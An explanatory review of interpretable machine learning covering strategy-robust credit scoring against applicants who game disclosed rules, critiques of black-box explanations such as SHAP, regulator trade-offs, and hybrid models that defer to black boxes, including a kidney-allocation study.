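The researchers first measured how easily people could change each kind of behaviour by paying them at random to do more or less of it. Suppose a rule pays β cents for each unit of some behaviour, and changing the behaviour by d units costs a person ½cd² in effort. The person gains most by choosing

new behaviour = natural behaviour + β/c.

The 2026 online appendix gives estimates of c for dozens of behaviours, including 0.03 for sending a text and 0.48 for making a call. At these values, paying 0.3 cents per text or call would lead the average person to send ten more texts and make 0.6 more calls a week.

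If everybody sent exactly ten more texts, the lender could subtract ten from each count and lose no accuracy. Accuracy falls because some people change their behaviour more than others. The 2020 version estimates that a person at the 90th percentile of gaming ability finds it 2.5 times as easy to change their behaviour as a person at the 10th percentile. A high text count may therefore reflect skill at gaming the rule instead of income.

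Björkegren and colleagues' remedy is to choose the weights that will predict best after people have responded to them. Their "strategy-robust" rule minimises the average of

(outcome − α − β × (natural behaviour + β/c))²,

where α is a constant. An ordinary linear model leaves out the β/c. The new rule puts less weight on behaviour that is easy to fake, even if it was the best predictor in the original data. In effect, α also subtracts the average amount of gaming from everyone's score, so people who don't game the rule bear part of the cost.

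In the final stage, some participants knew only what the app was trying to predict. Others also saw the exact formula and could use sliders to see how a change in behaviour would affect their payment. Disclosure reduced the performance of standard rules by 23% (standard error 5.9 percentage points) and that of strategy-robust rules by 9.3% (standard error 4.2 points). In the 2020 version, the reduction for strategy-robust rules was about 8%.

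The appendix also uses the estimated costs to predict the typical error (RMSE, in dollars) of the rules for income.

| Rule for predicting income | Secret | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.572 | 3.876 |
| Strategy-robust | 3.584 | 3.591 |

If the lender keeps the rule secret, making it robust raises the predicted error by only 0.3%. If the lender discloses it, the standard rule's error rises by 8.5% and the robust rule's by 0.2%. But neither rule predicts income well. In the 2020 version, a standard rule with three inputs explained only about 2% of the variation in income, so the disclosed standard rule would probably do worse than assigning everyone the average income, and the disclosed robust rule would probably do only slightly better than that average.

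*Manipulation-Proof Prediction*, a summary by Columbia University's development-policy centre (CDEP), describes the trade-off between transparency and performance as small in this setting. A loss of 9.3% may or may not be small, depending on the comparison. On TabArena, replacing an EBM with CatBoost reduced regression error by about 7% on average. The data and methods differ, but the figures suggest that disclosing a rule can reduce accuracy about as much as restricting its form. Benchmarks don't measure the loss of accuracy from disclosure because the people in their data never saw the rule.

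The Kenyan rules were short linear formulas whether or not participants could see them, so the 23% and 9.3% measure only the effect of disclosure, not the effect of restricting the rules to a simple form. A lender can avoid the disclosure effect by keeping a readable rule secret, but then applicants and outside critics can't check it. Secrecy may also stop working as borrowers learn from experience which behaviours raise their scores.

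The estimates come from weekly payments, not from loans that people badly need, and a published credit rule would give applicants much longer to find ways around it. Lenders could rely on behaviour that is harder to fake. In the study, for instance, people could change the average length of their calls more easily than the variation in length from call to call. But applicants would find a rule based on that variation harder to understand.

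## Is a black box with explanations, or a mixed model, a better choice?

A readable explanation of a black box usually leaves out part of what the black box does, so it can't replace a readable model where somebody has to check every decision. An explanation can still be enough for a narrower purpose. In a study of credit scoring, requiring explanations aimed at one known problem gave better results than limiting the lender to a five-input formula. Mixed models use readable rules for some cases and a black box for the rest. As the rules handle more of the cases, these models lose almost no accuracy on some data sets but lose it steadily on others.

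### Why a readable explanation leaves something out

Rudin objects mainly to explanations that are separate models built to imitate a black box, such as a small tree trained on its predictions. (Distillation trains the tree in the same way but then deploys it.) She argues that these explanations "must be wrong" for some inputs, because if the tree matched the black box everywhere, the lender could use the tree instead.

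If the black box is more accurate because it captures patterns that no small tree can represent, a small tree trained on its predictions will miss those patterns. If the black box is more accurate only because it has lower estimation error, the tree might match it, and the lender could then deploy a readable model.

Rudin gives the example of an explanation that agrees with the black box in 90% of cases. The explanation is wrong in the other 10%, and a user who doesn't know which cases those are can't trust either the explanation or the black box.

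An explanation can also match a model's predictions but give the wrong reasons for them. ProPublica approximated the COMPAS risk score with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race even among people of the same age and criminal history. Rudin argues that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not use race. If racial groups differ in age, the race term in a linear model can capture part of a nonlinear effect of age.

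For images, a common explanation is a heat map of the areas that influenced the network. Rudin shows two such maps for a photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". The maps look almost the same, so they show which parts of the image the network used but not how it used them.

She proposes that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision without first proving that no interpretable model has similar accuracy. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, she and her co-authors expected that black boxes would then rarely, if ever, be used for such decisions. That expectation depends on accuracy gaps being small, so it is less secure now that the best foundation model reduces an EBM's error by about 18% on TabArena.

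### What an incomplete explanation can still do

A lender can detect some of the failures that worry Rudin. It can run both the tree and the black box on each applicant and withhold the explanation when the two disagree. With 90% agreement, one applicant in ten would get no explanation instead of a wrong one. This check doesn't solve the COMPAS problem, because two models can agree on a prediction for different reasons.

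A statement about a model can also be true but incomplete. For example, a lender might tell an applicant that the model would have approved her loan if she had made one fewer late payment. Anyone with access to the model can check this by changing that input and running the model again. The statement is exactly right for her, but it can't be used to predict the model's decision on the next applicant.

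In *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees*, Schwartz, Berton and van Erven (2026) set a stricter standard. (They did not write the credit-scoring study by Schwartz and colleagues.) They point out that users typically don't know how accurate a local approximation is or which cases it holds for, so they require an explanation to be sufficient, meaning that any two cases with the same explanation get the same prediction. A path through a decision tree meets this standard, but the statement about late payments does not.

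More detail can make an explanation more faithful but harder to read. The method in *Locally Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Machine Learning Models* (Joshi, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) lets the user choose from a set of trees that balance faithfulness and readability differently. For each tree, it verifies that no slightly different balance would improve one without worsening the other.

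The best reply to Rudin is that many users don't need a copy of the model. For example, a regulator who wants to know whether a credit model favours one group needs an accurate statistic about its predictions. This is compatible with Rudin's suggestion to rename most explanations "summaries of predictions", because a summary can be correct even if nobody could use it to reproduce the model.

### Turning an explanation into a predictor

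Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, measure how much of a model its explanation conveys by trying to rebuild the predictions from the explanation. For SHAP, which divides each prediction into contributions from the inputs, they proceed as follows:

1. Compute the SHAP contributions for a sample of training cases.
2. For each input, sort the cases into 20 groups by the input's value and average its contributions within each group. Joining the averages gives a curve.
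3. For a new case, read off the height of each curve, add the heights together and add a constant.

The result has the form of a GAM, but its curves come from the explanation rather than from a fit to the outcomes. Selbæk and Hammer did not intend it for deployment. They built such predictors for four kinds of black box (random forests, boosted trees, neural networks and support vector machines) on 13 real data sets. The table gives the average AUC for predicting the true outcomes on the eight classification data sets. The last column gives the share of the variance in the black box's predictions that the rebuilt predictor reproduces, averaged over all 13 data sets.

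| Predictor | AUC | Variance of the black box's predictions reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Black boxes (average of four) | 0.917 | |
| Spline GAM fitted to the outcomes | 0.900 | |
| Curves from SHAP | 0.895 | 80% |
| Partial dependence curves | 0.890 | 70% |
| Linear model | 0.883 | |
| Curves from LIME | 0.845 | 54% |

A partial dependence curve shows the average prediction when one input is set to a given value in every record and the other inputs stay as recorded. Selbæk and Hammer prove that the sum of these curves is the closest additive approximation to the black box when the inputs are independent. Inputs in real data are rarely independent, and SHAP reproduced the black box better than partial dependence did on 12 of the 13 real data sets.

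Selbæk and Hammer think these results are some evidence against Rudin's position. The black box is more accurate than the GAM, and the SHAP curves predict the outcomes almost as well as the GAM does. Someone who uses the black box therefore gains accuracy and loses little of what the GAM would have shown.

But an AUC close to the GAM's doesn't make the explanation faithful to the black box. The SHAP curves leave about a fifth of the variance in the black box's predictions unexplained, whereas the GAM's curves describe its predictions completely. The SHAP curves also leave out interactions, which Selbæk and Hammer consider the source of the remaining AUC gap between 0.900 and 0.917, so the explanation is least informative about the patterns that make the black box worth using.

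Suppose, for example, that a black box perfectly predicts x₁x₂, the product of two independent ±1 inputs. When both inputs are +1, the prediction is 1 and SHAP credits 0.5 to each input. When x₁ is +1 and x₂ is −1, the prediction is −1 and each input gets −0.5. In both cases the credits correctly sum to the prediction. But the contribution of x₁ = +1 is 0.5 in half of the cases and −0.5 in the other half, so its average is zero. By symmetry, the curve of average contribution against input value is flat for both inputs, and a reader would conclude that neither input matters.

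This example also shows that the test can undervalue SHAP. An applicant's own SHAP values add up exactly to the difference between her prediction and the average prediction. Averaging them into curves discards information about her case.

The comparison has other limits. The GAM had no pair terms, so an EBM with a few of them might have closed part of the gap to the black boxes. Selbæk and Hammer did not test whether people understand the explanations, and one of their data sets would need 57 curves, one for each input. They also acknowledge that the AUC does not measure whether people can audit or contest a decision.

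Their study also casts doubt on some common measures of explanation quality. They damaged explanations, for example by shuffling the heights of each curve, and checked whether six measures gave the intact version a better score. Their own measure and two others did so at least 95% of the time on average. Two measures that give better scores to explanations concentrated on a few inputs scored the damaged version better about two times out of three, so a high score on such a measure is no evidence that an explanation is faithful.

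### When a regulator should allow complex models

*Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) analyzes when a partial explanation is better than a simple model. In its theory, a lender wants the most accurate prediction of repayment. A regulator also wants, for example, a smaller gap in scores between majority and minority applicants. The regulator can understand only a linear regression of the model's predictions on a few inputs, not the lender's whole model.

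The regulator can either limit the lender to linear formulas with a few inputs and choose the weights itself, or allow any model whose regression summary has the coefficients the regulator demands. Under the second option, the lender uses the regulator's coefficients for the linear part and its own preferred model for everything the summary does not capture.

Let m be the lender's preferred model, which is the regression function, and let g be the model that the regulator would choose if it could use any function. If the two disagree about the right prediction for some applicants, allowing complex models is better for the regulator exactly when

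smallest average of (m − g − linear formula)² < smallest average of (g − linear formula)².

The right side is a simple model's approximation error relative to the regulator's ideal. The left side is the part of the disagreement between lender and regulator that the summary can't capture.

Suppose the best five-input formula misses the regulator's ideal by an average squared error of 0.010. If the lender and the regulator disagree only about the weight of one input, and that input is in the summary, the disagreement adds no error and the regulator should allow complex models. If the lender would take extra risks on an unusual combination of inputs that the summary misses, and this adds 0.015, the regulator should insist on the simple formula. The simple formula is also better when the regulator's ideal is close to linear, because the formula can then approximate it with little error.

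The lender and the regulator may instead agree about every applicant's risk but care about different populations. Restricting the model can then only do harm, because the best simple formula depends on the population, while the regression function is the same for both. This part of the theory ignores estimation error.

The choice of inputs for the summary also matters. A general explanation uses the inputs that best predict repayment, but Blattner and colleagues prove that the regulator does better with a targeted explanation, which uses the inputs that best predict the disagreement. If the concern is a gap between groups, these are the inputs that best predict group membership.

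The test used the records of about 300,000 Americans who had opened a credit card. The complex model was a set of boosted trees with 518 inputs, and each explanation used five. Simulated lenders approved everyone whose predicted chance of repayment was at least 85%. The table, from the 2023 version of the paper, gives the gaps between majority and minority applicants in percentage points.

| Model | Mean squared error | Gap in approval rates | Gap in average predicted repayment |
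|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, no restriction | 0.0934 | 4.5 | 10.1 |
| Boosted trees, general explanation | 0.1025 | 0.9 | 4.6 |
| Boosted trees, targeted explanation | 0.1031 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| Five-input formula chosen by the regulator | 0.1142 | 1.0 | 3.5 |

The targeted explanation raised the error by 10% and removed the gap in approvals, while the five-input formula raised the error by 22% and left a gap of one point. The formula had the smaller gap in average predictions, so which of the two was fairer depends on the measure. The targeted explanation still did better on the regulator's overall objective, which combines the error with the gap in average predictions.

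This result counters Rudin's argument in one kind of use. The summary omits most of a model with 518 inputs, but the summary's coefficients are correct, and the regulator can enforce them. The result is much weaker evidence against readable models in general, because the only simple model tested was a linear formula with five inputs. A GAM or an EBM might have had a much lower error.

The regulator also has to know in advance what could go wrong. The pneumonia researchers, for example, discovered the asthma problem by reading a model, and could not have targeted an explanation at it before then.

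### Readable rules with a black box behind them

A mixed model replaces the black box for some cases rather than explaining it. Wang and Lin (2019), in *Hybrid Predictive Model*, first send each case to a short set of rules. If a rule applies, it makes the prediction. Otherwise, the black box does. They define a model's transparency as the share of cases that the readable part decides, so a black box has a transparency of 0 and a fully readable model has 1.

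Training starts from a finished black box and searches for the rules that minimise

error of the mixed model + α₁ × (number of conditions in the rules) − α₂ × transparency.

A larger α₁ produces shorter rules, and a larger α₂ makes the rules cover more cases. The search needs only the black box's predictions, so it also works with a commercial model whose details are secret. In a second version, a linear score replaces the rules. Very high or very low scores lead directly to a prediction, and the black box predicts the cases in between.

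The best results came from a survey of young people about violence and delinquency. Two rules with seven conditions in total were enough to classify 80% of the cases. The mixed model was right in 90.6% of all cases, compared with 90.4% for XGBoost alone. The difference is about two of the roughly 800 test cases, so the safe conclusion is that using the rules did not reduce accuracy.

On census data, the rules could take over about half of the cases before accuracy fell noticeably. On the other two datasets, accuracy fell steadily as the rules took over more cases. In one of these, which recorded whether drivers accepted a coupon, the best black box was right in 77.4% of cases and the best fully readable model in 67.8%, so there was more accuracy to lose.

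Being able to read the rules is useful in itself. One of the two rules in the survey predicts delinquency for young people who have been attacked with a weapon and threatened with a gun or knife, and whose friends have damaged property. A youth worker with no statistical training might well object to treating victims of violence as future offenders.

But the people the rules don't cover get no such explanation. Their outcomes tend to be the least certain, and they may have the most reason to question the decision. A transparency of 80% can therefore overstate how much a mixed model helps the people it affects.

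### Trees that can defer

Schwartz and colleagues extend mixed models to decision trees. Each leaf either predicts yes or no, or defers to the black box. The simplest of their three training methods grows an ordinary CART tree and then decides for each leaf separately. A leaf defers if

error rate of the black box in the leaf + λ < error rate of the leaf's majority label.

The constant λ is the penalty for giving up a readable prediction. Suppose it is 0.05. If the majority label is wrong for 20% of the cases in a leaf and the black box is wrong for 10%, the leaf defers to the black box, because 0.10 + 0.05 is less than 0.20. If the rates are 8% and 5%, the leaf keeps its own prediction, because 0.05 + 0.05 is more than 0.08.

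This method ignores the black box while the tree is growing. The second method accounts for the option to defer when choosing each split, and the third searches over whole trees. On 15 real data sets, the first method did almost as well as the others, although Schwartz and colleagues had expected it to serve only as a baseline. Averaged over all levels of transparency, the three methods' accuracies ranged from 84.8% to 85.4%. The third method was clearly better on three artificial problems that resemble x₁x₂, where CART cannot find a useful first split.

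They also prove a limit on how much the simple method can lose. For any cap on the share of cases that the tree may defer,

extra error ≤ E × (1 − 2E*) + δ + α.

The extra error is relative to the best possible tree that can defer. E is the CART tree's error when it never defers, and E* is the lowest error of any tree that never defers. The term δ is the loss from choosing the wrong leaves to defer, and α measures how unevenly the black box's mistakes are spread over the cases.

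If CART finds the best tree and both δ and α are zero, the bound is largest, at 12.5 percentage points, when E is 25%. It is 8 points when E is 10% and 1.9 points when E is 2%. These worst cases are much larger than the differences in the experiments, so the bound only partly explains why the simple method does so well. If the black box is very accurate for some groups of cases and inaccurate for others, α can be so large that the bound gives no guarantee. In a simulation of this kind, the other two methods did better than the simple one.

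The bound compares trees with one another. It does not limit how much accuracy the tree loses relative to the black box, or guarantee that the tree decides any particular share of the cases.

Schwartz and colleagues also applied the simple method to the CUB bird photographs. They trained a tree of depth eight on yes-or-no scores for 112 concepts, such as wing colour, and used a network that sees the whole image for the cases the tree didn't decide. The tree decided 57% of the cases, and the mixed model was as accurate as a concept bottleneck model whose final step was a neural network with about 60,000 weights. A reader can follow the tree's path from concepts to species, but the concept scores come from a network and may contain information about more than the named concepts.

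### Deciding how to place donor kidneys

*When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* applies a mixed model to a decision that must be made within hours. In 2023, almost 30% of the kidneys recovered from deceased donors in the United States were never transplanted. The organisations that place kidneys normally offer each one to patients in order of priority, and a kidney can deteriorate while successive patients are refused it or decline it. Placing it out of sequence is faster but passes over higher-priority patients.

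The models predict whether a patient will accept the kidney within the first 100 offers. They can make two kinds of mistake. Keeping a hard-to-place kidney in the normal sequence risks wasting it, and the researchers assign this a cost of 1. Taking an easily placed kidney out of sequence is unfair to the patients it bypasses, and they assign this a cost of 0.5. Decision cost is the average of these costs over all kidneys.

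If p is the chance of early acceptance, the expected loss is 1 − p in the normal sequence and 0.5p out of sequence. The two are equal at p = 2/3, so a kidney should leave the sequence when p is lower.

The readable part consists of a CART tree and a set of 80 rules selected from a random forest. The tree and the rule set each give a 99% confidence interval for p and recommend an action only if the whole interval lies on one side of 2/3. The system acts if both recommend the same action or if only one makes a recommendation. If their recommendations differ or neither makes one, the system defers the kidney to XGBoost, which stands in for a human expert in the study.

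On 21,574 test kidneys, the readable rules decided 93.5% of cases. The whole system's decision cost was 0.143, which is 9.1% higher than the 0.131 for XGBoost alone. The study's error rates show the effect on 1,000 kidneys, of which 345 are hard to place.

| Per 1,000 kidneys | XGBoost | Mixed model |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-to-place kidneys kept in sequence (cost 1) | 77 | 87 |
| Easily placed kidneys taken out of sequence (cost 0.5) | 108 | 111 |
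| Total cost | 131 | 143 |

Most of the extra loss comes from ten more hard-to-place kidneys staying in the normal sequence. Among kidneys with a better quality score that had gone unused, the mixed model flagged 70.1% for faster placement and XGBoost flagged 75.9%.

A more cautious system would have a lower decision cost. The tree and the rules agreed on 79.4% of kidneys, and for these the decision cost was 0.114, against 0.108 for XGBoost. If the system also deferred every kidney for which only one of them made a recommendation, its total decision cost would be about 4% higher than XGBoost's, but the readable rules would decide 79.4% of cases instead of 93.5%.

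The 9.1% figure depends on the weight of 0.5, which is a judgment about fairness and waste. A different weight would change both the threshold and the gap. Decision cost also treats past acceptances as correct and leaves out how patients fared after a transplant, so a model could have a low decision cost because it had learned doctors' outdated habits.

To look for such habits, the researchers asked an AI agent based on GPT-6 to compare the 113 readable rules with published medical research. The agent recommended keeping 62, sending 43 to physicians and considering the opposite action for eight. One of the eight takes kidneys out of sequence when the donor's blood has a very high level of creatinine, a sign of acute kidney injury, even if the kidney's overall quality score is good. Recent studies suggest that such an injury need not shorten the life of a transplant. Clinicians have not yet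 confirmed the agent's suggestions, but they would have to review only 113 rules instead of thousands of separate predictions.
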